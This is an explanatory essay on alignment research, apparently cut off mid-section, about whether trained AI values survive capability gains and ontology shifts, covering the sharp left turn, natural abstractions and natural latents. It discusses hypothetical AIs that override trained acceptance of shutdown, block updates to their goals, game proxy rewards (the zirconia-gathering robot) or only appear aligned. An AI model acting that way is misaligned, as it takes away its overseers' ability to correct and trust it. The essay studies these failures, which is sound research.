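# Why an AI's trained values might survive large capability gains: natural abstractions and shard theory

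## The argument that trained values break as an AI grows more capable

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Most of its practical methods apply to systems that people can still test and correct. A long-standing worry concerns a later stage, when a system that behaved well during training and testing becomes much more capable and the good behaviour stops. Those who hold this worry point out that added ability changes how a system pictures the world and reasons about its own aims, and that the good behaviour may have depended on both staying the same.

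Two lines of research give reasons to doubt that trained values break as an AI grows more capable. Proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis think that any capable mind would learn certain concepts, so a value tied to one of them could survive large gains in ability. Proponents of shard theory think that a trained agent has many values that are each active in particular contexts and bargain with one another instead of collapsing into a single goal. Both are replies to an argument that starts from the way developers train AI systems.

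### What training puts into a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm has the network predict the next piece of a text, measures the error (the "loss"), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough steps, the network contains a great deal of information about the world that produced the text, because that information improves its predictions.

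Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The network produces answers or actions, and something scores them: a human rater, a program that checks results, or a second network trained to imitate the raters (a "reward model"). The algorithm then changes the weights so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. The score itself stays outside the network. A comment on Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022) gives the example of a developer who catches an AI in a lie and penalizes it. The AI may end up with a rule such as "be honest where a human would lie", or with some alien rule that yields the same answers, and it need not end up wanting a high score. Developers choose the scores, but many different goals fit the same scores, so this choice does not determine which goal the AI learns.

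In this debate, a *value* is whatever inside an agent steers its choices toward some outcomes and away from others, whether or not the agent has feelings. An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to model the world, and an *ontology shift* is a change in those concepts. *Reflection* is an agent's reasoning about its own values, including revising or tidying them. A value *transfers* if it still steers the agent toward what the developers intended once the agent has become more capable.

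### The diamond gatherer

Alignment researchers often discuss these questions with diamonds, because diamond looks so easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment problems, counts as carbon any nucleus with six protons, and as diamond any carbon atom bound to exactly four others. (Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, later wrote a plan for training an agent that values diamonds.)

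Suppose developers train a robot to gather diamonds by rewarding it each time it drops one into a bin. The robot knows no chemistry, so it forms the concept "clear hard stone". It scores perfectly because every clear hard stone in the training mine is a diamond. Later it becomes more capable and learns atomic physics, and its model of the mine now contains atoms and bonds instead of stones. It is unclear what the robot would then gather.

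The robot might conclude that the clear hard stones were carbon lattices all along, and start gathering carbon lattices, including the cloudy and coloured diamonds it used to leave behind. This is the result the developers hoped for.

The robot might instead attach its goal to something its designers did not intend, such as the properties "clear" and "hard". In physics, these can mean transparency to visible light and resistance to scratching, and cubic zirconia does well on both. A robot that values those two properties would be acting consistently with its values if it built a zirconia factory. In the training mine, nobody could have told it apart from a robot that valued diamond.

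The goal might also lose the thing it refers to. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes the extreme case of a theoretical agent that has unlimited computing power but can only consider universes made of classical, indivisible atoms. Its goal is to increase the amount of diamond, which it measures by counting carbon atoms as basic elements of its model. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, the agent cannot adopt the new theory. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer and ignores the diamonds in front of it. The article presents the example as unrealistic, but it shows that an agent whose goal has lost what it refers to would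 not necessarily stop acting.

Even in the good outcome, once the robot learns about neutrons, it has to choose whether to count carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon with the same chemistry, as carbon. The concept "clear hard stone" doesn't settle this. Arbital's written definition does, by allowing any number of neutrons, but a trained robot has only what it learned in training. Physics alone doesn't answer this question or the one *Ontology identification* compares it to, which is how much to care about chimpanzees after learning that minds are made of parts, some of which chimpanzees share.

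The problem can also arise without new physics. An AI that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its own computations has also changed its concepts, and according to the article, this kind of shift would probably come much earlier. The article also discusses having the AI ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret a goal. But "programmer" is a concept too, so the AI would first have to find the programmers in its new model.

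### De Blanc's translation between world models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, set out a mathematical version of the problem. His agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The function covers the states of an old model, $O_0$:

$$U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$$

The agent then comes to believe that a new model, $O_1$, is more accurate. $U$ assigns no values to the states of $O_1$, so the agent cannot evaluate its plans until it translates $U$ to apply to those states. De Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis.

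An easy way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders want changes in the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, a robot that values camera images of diamonds can hold a photograph of a diamond up to its lens.

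His own proposal is a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The composition $U \circ \phi$ then gives every new state a utility. To find $\phi$, he restricted himself to models with finitely many hidden states. Each model has a table $T^x$ for every action $x$, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and a table $A$ of what the agent senses in each state. He also introduced a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other: translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Closeness here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, a measure of how badly one probability distribution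 approximates another. Written out, the quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five squares. The program's best map sends each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility function assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which matches common sense.

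The example works partly because the agent can see the place it wants to reach. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give full utility to the fourth square of the new five-square model and about half to the middle square. It is hard to say whether that is right, because the old goal was defined without a fifth square. The search also found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, and each could translate the goal differently. De Blanc reported the best of ten runs. He described the method as ad hoc and as needing too much computation for large models, and he left open what to do when sensors or motors change or when the models are continuous.

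More fundamentally, the criterion scores a map on how well it preserves predictions, without regard to what the designer cared about. For the diamond gatherer, "transparent solid above a certain hardness" might well be a more faithful match for "clear hard stone" than "carbon lattice" is. A translation that scored perfectly would then lead to the zirconia factory. De Blanc's agent at least has an explicit utility function that a programmer could translate before switching the agent on. A trained network has no explicit utility function, so the translation happens, well or badly, as a by-product of further learning.

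### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that transfer will fail by default, not just that it could. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. He calls the event he predicts the "sharp left turn".

He expects that a system will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in each. He does not think the system would need to rewrite its own code, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to do that. In his view, the leap happens because good thinking is a kind of attractor. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make workable plans, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies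 counting apples. A system that gets close to this structure tends to be drawn closer. But the structure doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and nothing pulls its goals as strongly toward what the developers wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had explained this asymmetry shortly before, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), in terms that later writers often quote. When an agent has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" because its predictions fail, and training or the agent's own reasoning can then correct the belief. A goal that matches the developers' intentions in every training case but differs from them elsewhere causes no such failure. If the diamond gatherer believes that diamonds float, it will search ponds, find nothing and change its mind. But if it values clear, hard stones when its developers wanted it to value diamonds, it can fill a bin with zirconia without any of its predictions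 failing.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, extends the point to how an agent corrects itself. Suppose training has left a model with a false hunch that answers to logarithm problems start with the digit 2. Eventually some code will fail to run or a simulated bridge will behave oddly, and the model will track down the error because it gets in the way of the model's goals. Now suppose that training for niceness has left the model with both niceness and a desire to make people depend on it. The model may notice this, but what it does next depends on the desires it already has. It could drop the desire for dependence, drop the niceness, or blend the two into something new. The essay adds that imperfect training still teaches general ability. If developers meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia,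 the model would still become more knowledgeable, but a similar mistake in training its values would give it different values from the ones they intended.

Soares's further and most contested claim is that growing ability tends to break the safeguards developers have added, as well as leaving the goal unprotected. He imagines a company that concludes alignment was easy after training its AI to accept shutdown in video games, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. Once the system reasons well in general, it can see that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches it off. Its trained habit of accepting shutdown then conflicts with a conclusion it keeps reaching through its best reasoning, and Soares expects that reasoning to override the habit.

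Both writers rest much of their case on human evolution. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors for reproductive success, yet humans now use contraception. Yudkowsky reasonably calls this the only known case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence, but one case cannot establish a rule. Humans also still like sweet food and sex, so the drives that evolution installed largely persisted through an enormous growth in knowledge. Those drives were proxies for reproduction from the beginning, and new technology exposed the difference. Evolution is therefore good evidence that training can install a proxy that looks right until the options change, but much weaker evidence that a value that matched the intention at the start would later diverge from it.

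Soares admits that his prediction is hard to test. He says in advance that good performance on moral questions would not reassure him, and he concedes that people have already seen most of the warning evidence he expects.

### How much a small error would matter

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that transferring human values nearly intact would not be good enough, because they have many components and losing a single one can make the future worthless. In his best-known example, a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery or love without caring whether they are about something real. He also denied that a capable mind would acquire the missing component by itself. He argued that an efficient agent explores only as long as the expected benefit justifies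 it and then repeats the best option it has found, so the human taste for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution.

Each of these examples assumes that the flawed mind shapes the entire future and pushes its goal to the limit, and their conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. A jeweller's apprentice who cannot tell zirconia from diamond costs the shop some money, whereas an agent that converts every available atom into zirconia leaves no diamonds at all. How closely a value has to transfer therefore depends on how much power the agent has and whether anyone can still correct it.

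### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge (2024) argued the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, mainly because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. Similarly, reward models work well even though they are often just a small network or a single layer on top of the large model that acts, and developers spend little effort on them. Millidge added that an agent unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually do fine, but it has no such shortcut when it is unsure how to act. And because people write about their values constantly, a language model gains a good understanding of them in pretraining with almost no extra effort.

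This is a serious argument against one version of the worry, that a powerful AI will do terrible things because it has misunderstood what people want. Soares, however, grants that the AI will understand human values and doubts that this understanding will guide its actions. A robot can know what its developers meant by "diamond" and still collect zirconia. Millidge himself wrote that he did not fully understand how to instil values in an agent whose behaviour comes partly from trained habit, and he warned that an agent which optimizes directly against a reward model may find cases that the model scores wrongly.

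The evidence from small reward models also has a weakness related to ontology shift. A single layer can judge outcomes because the large model underneath has already organized the world into convenient concepts, so the layer's simplicity depends on that particular ontology. If further learning reorganizes those concepts, the layer will still take its input from the same positions in the network, but those positions may represent something different.

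### Where the debate stands after Byrnes's review

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviewed both sides and traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how an advanced AI will work. He described open-ended progress as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on them. Evolution and science both work this way. Each turn of the loop gives the agent new concepts and options, so an agent that runs it without help keeps moving itself into situations nobody trained it for. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models did not run such a loop on their own to any significant degree, and joked that this might already be out of date.

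Byrnes agreed with Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn and a co-originator of shard theory, that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and he offered a fable instead. A designer named Ev builds the human brain 100,000 years ago, including its learning algorithm and innate drives, because she wants people to reproduce successfully. She tests her design in Pleistocene Africa, is satisfied, and returns today to find ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception, and people taking drugs to alter the hunger and the attention she gave them. Byrnes concludes that Ev would be surprised, even though she designed every drive herself. He considers it pointless to ask whether she should be pleased, because she is fictional and her exact wishes are open.

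On this account, Millidge's argument holds for an AI whose motivation to be helpful or obedient is already robust, since that motivation can guide it through a wide range of new tasks. Byrnes asks whether the motivation would stay robust while the loop keeps replacing the concepts the AI uses to represent it. He considers several grounds for hope but leans pessimistic. People might stay involved at every step and restate their wishes as new options appear. He thinks people use current models this way but expects that to end. An AI might also apply its inventiveness only to technical problems and never to its own motives, which he thinks is possible but not assured. Developers also have tools that Ev lacked, such as interpretability (methods for reading a network's internal workings), and might use them to make a chosen concept the AI's explicit goal. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but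 the goal would have to survive repeated ontology shifts, and he knows of no precedent for that.

In a comment on the review, one reader answered that developers give language models a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev's few crude drives, and that if progress is gradual, they can repair each generation before training the next. Byrnes replied that the transition he means has not happened yet, so the good behaviour of models from before it cannot settle the matter. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves his opponents with little evidence they could offer before the transition. A slow transition would still help, because it would give developers a chance to see values change while they could still step in.

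### Losing the referent and rewriting the value

The arguments above conflate two failures with different causes. In the first, a value loses its referent because the agent's concepts change. What steered it toward diamonds now steers it toward zirconia, or toward nothing. This can happen without the agent reasoning about its values. In the second, the agent changes a value by reflecting on it. It knows exactly what a diamond is, considers why it gathers diamonds, and decides to stop or to gather something else. Some researchers expect reflection to replace a loose collection of values with a few simple principles, a process they call value systematization.

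Earlier theoretical work shows that protecting an agent's goal from change can make the goal more likely to become outdated. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) studies agents that compute their utility function from a learned model of the environment. Because the model is approximate, so is the utility function, and designers should want the agent to update both as it learns. But an agent that maximizes its current utility function may predict that an update would lead it to pursue something else, and act to block the update. It would then keep a goal that fits an outdated picture of the world. An agent that accepts updates avoids this problem, but its values remain open to change.

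Whether an agent protects its values depends on which values it uses to judge future outcomes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that use their current utility function from "hedonistic" agents that use whichever one they will have later. A hedonistic diamond gatherer has a motive to start valuing gravel, because gravel is easier to find, while a gatherer that judges by its current values has a motive to resist that change. These definitions assume a single explicit utility function, which a trained network may not have. The network may be more like a person who takes a drug to suppress an appetite, using one value as a reason to change another.

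The natural abstraction reply mainly addresses the worry that a value will no longer refer to anything. If any capable mind arrives at the concept "diamond", then a value tied to that concept still has something to refer to after the robot learns physics, though the robot could reflect and decide against diamonds. Shard theory addresses both failures. Its proponents claim that an agent with many values will look for ways to reconnect them to a changed picture of the world and will resist reflection that would erase them.

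## The natural abstraction reply: tying a value to a concept that capable minds share

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, developed the natural abstraction reply. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he starts by imagining a program that simulates some people molecule by molecule. The program can predict anything they will do, including actions that stem from their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But it represents them only as molecules and their movements, and nothing in it marks which patterns are the values. Anyone who wanted an AI to promote what these people care about would still need a rule for finding those patterns.

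Wentworth calls supplying such a rule "pointing". He considers learning people's values the easy part, since any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values somewhere, and pointing the hard part. Soares would agree that learning them is the easy part. Diamond is an unusually convenient case because a programmer could run Arbital's definition, a carbon atom bound to four others, over a list of atoms. Nobody has a comparable rule for trees, let alone for human welfare.

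A related difficulty is that people care about trees, cars and other people, which are variables in their own models of the world, rather than about quantum fields. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives the example of someone who plants a tree and wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. If "the tree" is a variable in the planter's head, something has to connect it to an object in the garden. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says this connection is not automatic. He expects it to exist because of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

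### Information that reaches far away

Trees raise the same problem as values, because a molecule-level simulation of a forest contains every tree without marking any of them. Yet researchers often find a simple representation of "tree" in neural networks that learned only to predict their data, such as a single neuron or a direction in the combined activity of a few neurons. Because this happens with different network designs and different data, Wentworth looked for an explanation in the trees themselves.

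The exact positions of a tree's molecules and the exact pattern of its bark have only tiny effects on distant things, and the random motion of the air between the tree and an observer masks those effects. A much shorter description, such as where the tree stands, how tall it is and whether it is in leaf, captures what still matters at a distance. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes all the information that is relevant far away, and if the summary stays much the same whichever distant things one considers.

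"Far away" can also mean far in the future. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) uses the example of gas in a box. The molecules keep colliding, and each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. Wentworth estimated in the AXRP interview that for billiard balls, each collision roughly doubles the error. Thirty collisions then multiply it by $2^{30}$, about a billion, so an error of a nanometre grows to about a metre. The only information about the gas that survives is what the collisions leave unchanged: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Wentworth argues that a human, a superintelligence and an alien would all end up predicting the gas from these three numbers. *The Plan − 2023 Version* quotes Soares making a similar point, so the two sides agree at least about gases.

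Trees are messier than gases, and for them Wentworth also relies on real systems having limited capacity. A water bottle has roughly $10^{24}$ particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. A system can use those few numbers to predict where the bottle will be without tracking every particle. The molecule-level simulation doesn't need such summaries because it tracks all the particles.

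This second reason could weaken as AI improves, because memory and computing power can grow. Chaos, by contrast, limits any observer with imperfect measurements, however intelligent. Wentworth claimed only that real systems would need natural abstractions "for the foreseeable future". Simulating a whole forest molecule by molecule is a very remote prospect, but it is easier to imagine an AI that can store and process much more detailed summaries than people can, and therefore divides the forest up differently.

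### The three claims in the hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
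- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might allow short summaries that people mostly don't use. Or people might all use the same summaries because their brains are alike, in which case an AI with a different design could use others. Wentworth thought experiments should test abstractability and human-compatibility, and hoped that theorems would settle much of convergence. He proposed simulating realistic systems in detail to see whether the information that travels far is compact and whether people would recognize it. He also wanted to train different kinds of learners in a world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them.

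One of Wentworth's arguments for the hypothesis is based on how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are about $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and everything else. A learner that started with no preference among these rules would need around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled images to find the right one. So the baby must already divide the scene into a few candidate things and only need to learn which one the word refers to.

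This is good evidence that babies have strong expectations about what counts as a thing. It is weaker evidence for convergence, because evolution may have built those expectations into human brains, and an AI would not inherit them. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* similarly commented that the concepts a mind learns depend on both the world and the mind's built-in biases, such as expecting patterns to recur and to hold together in space. But the reviewer expected future learning algorithms to share these biases because they are so useful. The reviewer also suggested that naturalness is a matter of degree. People can form a concept such as "head or thumb but not any other body part", for example, but it would hardly ever occur to them.

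### What happens to the diamond gatherer

If the hypothesis is true, it offers an answer to the ontology shift. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth writes that natural abstractions "should be stable across shifts in lower-level ontology". The information that matters at a distance depends on how the world works, which does not change when someone finds a better theory of its smallest parts. When physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and explained it as the motion of molecules, they kept the concept of temperature, so an instruction to keep a room at 20 degrees still meant the same thing.

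De Blanc needed a program to search for a translation between the old model and the new one. If the old concept was a natural abstraction, the new model should already contain an equivalent, because a capable mind would need one to make predictions. The task is then to find that equivalent.

Diamond looks like a good candidate for a natural abstraction. An observer who knows that a stone is a carbon lattice can predict how it will scratch glass, bend light and conduct heat, and can expect the same of other diamonds. The exact positions of its impurity atoms matter far less. When the robot from the training mine learns atomic physics, its model of a one-carat stone contains about $10^{22}$ atoms. Going through them all whenever it needed to know whether the stone would cut glass would waste computation, so the robot should keep a variable for whether something is diamond, and a goal tied to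 that variable would still refer to diamonds.

But the robot might value transparency and hardness instead. These are also short summaries that help to predict distant events, and they also survive the move to atomic physics. The robot's goal would then stay stable, and it would still build the zirconia factory. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to think that a goal won't lose its referent, but it doesn't ensure that the referent was the right one. If the robot learns only natural concepts, though, its developers have far fewer possible goals to rule out, and withholding the reward for a few pieces of zirconia might rule out the most likely wrong one.

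Even a natural concept can change at its edges. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Wentworth about whales, which people once counted as fish. Wentworth answered that concepts are clusters of similar things without sharp boundaries, and that whales lie near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Once biologists could read genomes, classifying animals by descent became more useful for most purposes, so people grouped whales with mammals. He said that comparing whales to fish still helps when thinking about body shape.

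An AI that learned to protect fish before it knew any genetics would probably keep protecting cod after learning some, but it might treat whales differently. Such changes matter most in an agent that pursues its goal as far as it can, because it will look for whatever is easiest to get that still meets the goal. The diamond gatherer might discover that the easiest diamonds to produce are specks a few atoms across, and crush the mine's diamonds into dust.

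### "Alignment By Default" and its odds

*Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary AI development might produce an AI with human values without anyone deliberately solving the pointing problem. The first step is training a network to make predictions about a world with people in it. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason that "tree" is. He expects a network to learn people's values as part of what it learns about people, much as it learns branching patterns as part of what it learns about trees. He put the probability at about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values.

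He later complained that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, the things people care about. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, which vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. In another comment, he explained that the 70% was his probability that the hypothesis and the claim about inputs were both true, and he raised it to at least 85%.

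The second step is to train the network on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy for human values, but if the network already has a simple representation of those values, using it may be the easiest way to score well. The data would have to be good enough to favour this representation but too noisy for the network to learn how people had produced them. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the first step succeeded. He thought the most likely failure was an AI that only looks aligned, because developers would keep whichever systems seemed to behave well.

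The reviewer who raised the point about built-in biases compared this step to meeting a stranger who speaks another language and points at two power outlets. An observer will assume that the stranger means power outlets, and won't consider "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". Another reviewer restated the idea in terms of learning theory. The number of labelled examples a learner needs depends on how complicated the target is to describe, and a target that is very complicated in terms of raw data can be simple to describe with concepts the learner already has. Shared concepts can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but someone still has to provide some examples of the right thing.

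Multiplying Wentworth's two estimates gives between 7% and 14%, and he put the whole path at about 10%. For the long term he suggested "maybe half that", because an aligned AI would still have to help align more capable successors, and its developers would have no sure way to check that it was aligned itself. He also thought that if the path worked, the AI would have a basically correct model of human values, and so would avoid starting a process in which small errors in its values might grow as each generation designs the next.

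Wentworth, who originated the idea, thought that alignment by default would probably fail, and the reviewer who discussed power outlets thought that even a 10% chance of success was much too high. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth wrote that he still expected the part about natural abstractions to work. He attributed the low odds to the plan to "throw reward at nets and iterate", because people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's behaviour and a capable learner will learn those errors too.

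### Wentworth's difference from Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for the smallest difference in belief that would explain most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to think in concepts alien to people. When Wentworth changed this one assumption in his own model, he reached roughly Yudkowsky's conclusions, and a 99% chance of doom then seemed reasonable to him.

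To show why, he described an extreme case in which no faithful translation exists between human concepts and the AI's. Developers could not give the AI human values. They could not even rely on it to follow instructions, because the words would have no accurate counterpart in its thinking. If the AI wanted to keep humans around, it would have its own idea of what a "human" is and might replace people with something that fits that idea but takes fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, would also fail unless it was a natural concept even for a very alien mind. Greater capability would make the AI's concepts stranger still.

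Wentworth called this version oversimplified. In the version he considers more realistic, a translation exists but is very long in the AI's terms, so developers would need great precision to give the AI the intended goal. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have reasonably short translations, and all of these approaches become possible again, though he did not claim they would be easy. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this difference at 10–20%.

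Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI, but that he expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, including human values. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even if a short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this, because he also does not expect ordinary training to do it.

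Wentworth argues that a capable AI will probably contain concepts worth aiming at, but he wants to aim at them by means other than today's training methods. He is not defending those methods, which limits what the reply can show.

### Pointing without training

His preferred plan is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, find a good goal among them, and write that goal directly into the part of the AI that makes plans. He calls this last step "Retarget the Search". It assumes the AI has a general planning process that can work toward any goal, much as a navigation app can find a route to any address.

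One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thinks this assumption is wrong, because values are normally spread across a mind's habits, drives and principles. The commenter asks what it would take to edit a person so that they devoted their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and argues that the person would eventually wonder why they were doing this and be pulled away by everything else they cared about. Another commenter answered that people can imagine having quite different goals and plan for them nearly as well as for their real ones, which suggests that planning ability can be separated from goals, at least for a while. The first commenter accepted that an edit might work for ten minutes but still doubted that it would last for decades. Shard theorists describe trained agents much as the first commenter describes people, so if they are right, an AI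 may have no single place where a goal could be written.

Wentworth's plan had changed little by the end of 2025. He described two lines of work: identifying which physical systems have natural abstractions, and explaining how learning systems come to represent them. He had made more progress on the first, where his "major foothold" was natural latents, a mathematical account of when a concept must be shared. The second was still "wide open". The hypothesis is therefore strongest for systems such as gases, where physics largely determines the abstractions, and much less developed on what a trained network will learn.

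Some readers thought he was generalizing from too few simple examples. One compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) was more hopeful about convergence, writing that in practice the most efficient way for an AI to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and then "correcting" them. Each correction would be a small ontology shift, and a value tied to the concept would transfer only if the correction preserved the part people cared about.

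## Natural latents: when a concept provably survives a change of world model

Wentworth's argument about gases and trees explains why different minds might share a concept, but it gives an agent no way to check whether a particular concept will survive its next change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem that provides such a check under certain assumptions. It concerns two agents that make the same predictions about part of the world but explain them with different concepts. They could be a human and an AI, or the same AI before and after it learns atomic physics. The theorem identifies which of the first agent's concepts can be derived from the second agent's concepts, whatever those are. Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are common in practice, partly because separately trained networks often have similar internals, and they wanted conditions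 that would guarantee that a concept is shared.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose an agent observes two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two distant lumps of gas in the same box, or a stone's appearance and the result of a scratch test. A *latent variable* $\Lambda$ is something the agent uses to explain these observations but does not observe directly. In these examples, $\Lambda$ could be the temperature of the gas or the kind of stone.

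A latent *mediates* between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it accounts for everything they have to do with each other. Once the agent knows $\Lambda$, seeing $X_1$ tells it nothing more about $X_2$:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

A latent is *redundant* if each observation reveals it without the other. In that case there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that, with probability 1,

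$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A *natural latent* meets both conditions, and temperature comes close to being one. You can measure it with a thermometer in either lump of gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one lump gives you no more information about the molecules in the other.

For a smaller example that can be checked by hand, let $S$, $A$ and $B$ be three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let $X_1 = (S, A)$ and $X_2 = (S, B)$. Then $S$ is a natural latent. It is redundant because either observation reveals it, and it mediates because once $S is known, only $A$ and $B$ remain unknown, and they are independent. The pair $(S, A)$ also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because $X_2$ carries no information about $A$. A constant is trivially redundant, because its value is known without looking at either observation, but it doesn't mediate, because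 $X_1$ and $X_2$ still have $S$ in common. $S$ holds, in the words of *A visual guide to natural latents*, "all and only" the shared information.

### Why every mediator determines every redundant latent

The central result is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two observations. Information can travel between the ends only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

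The proof starts by fixing a value of $\Lambda$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both of these equal $\Lambda'$. If $\Lambda'$ takes some value $v$ with probability $p$, then both functions equal $v$ with probability $p$, because they always agree, and with probability $p^2$, because they are independent. So $p = p^2$, which means $p$ is 0 or 1. $\Lambda'$ therefore has only one possible value once $\Lambda$ is fixed.

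Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the result still holds with small errors. Entropy, $H(Y \mid Z)$, is the average number of bits someone who knows $Z$ still needs in order to specify $Y$. Mutual information, $I(Y; Z)$, is the average number of bits that either variable reveals about the other. The mediation error is whatever information $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share after the agent learns $\Lambda$, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. The two redundancy errors are $\epsilon_1 = H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $\epsilon_2 = H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. Two steps then give the bound:

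$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + \epsilon_1,$$

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_2.$$

The first inequality holds because $X_1$ leaves at most $\epsilon_1$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. The second holds because any information $X_1$ adds about $\Lambda'$ is either also in $X_2$, which the mediation error limits, or missing from $X_2$, which the second redundancy error limits. Together they give $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$.

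### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell call the two agents Alice and Bob. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and on the probability of every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also assumes that each agent's latent mediates between the two observations. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else.

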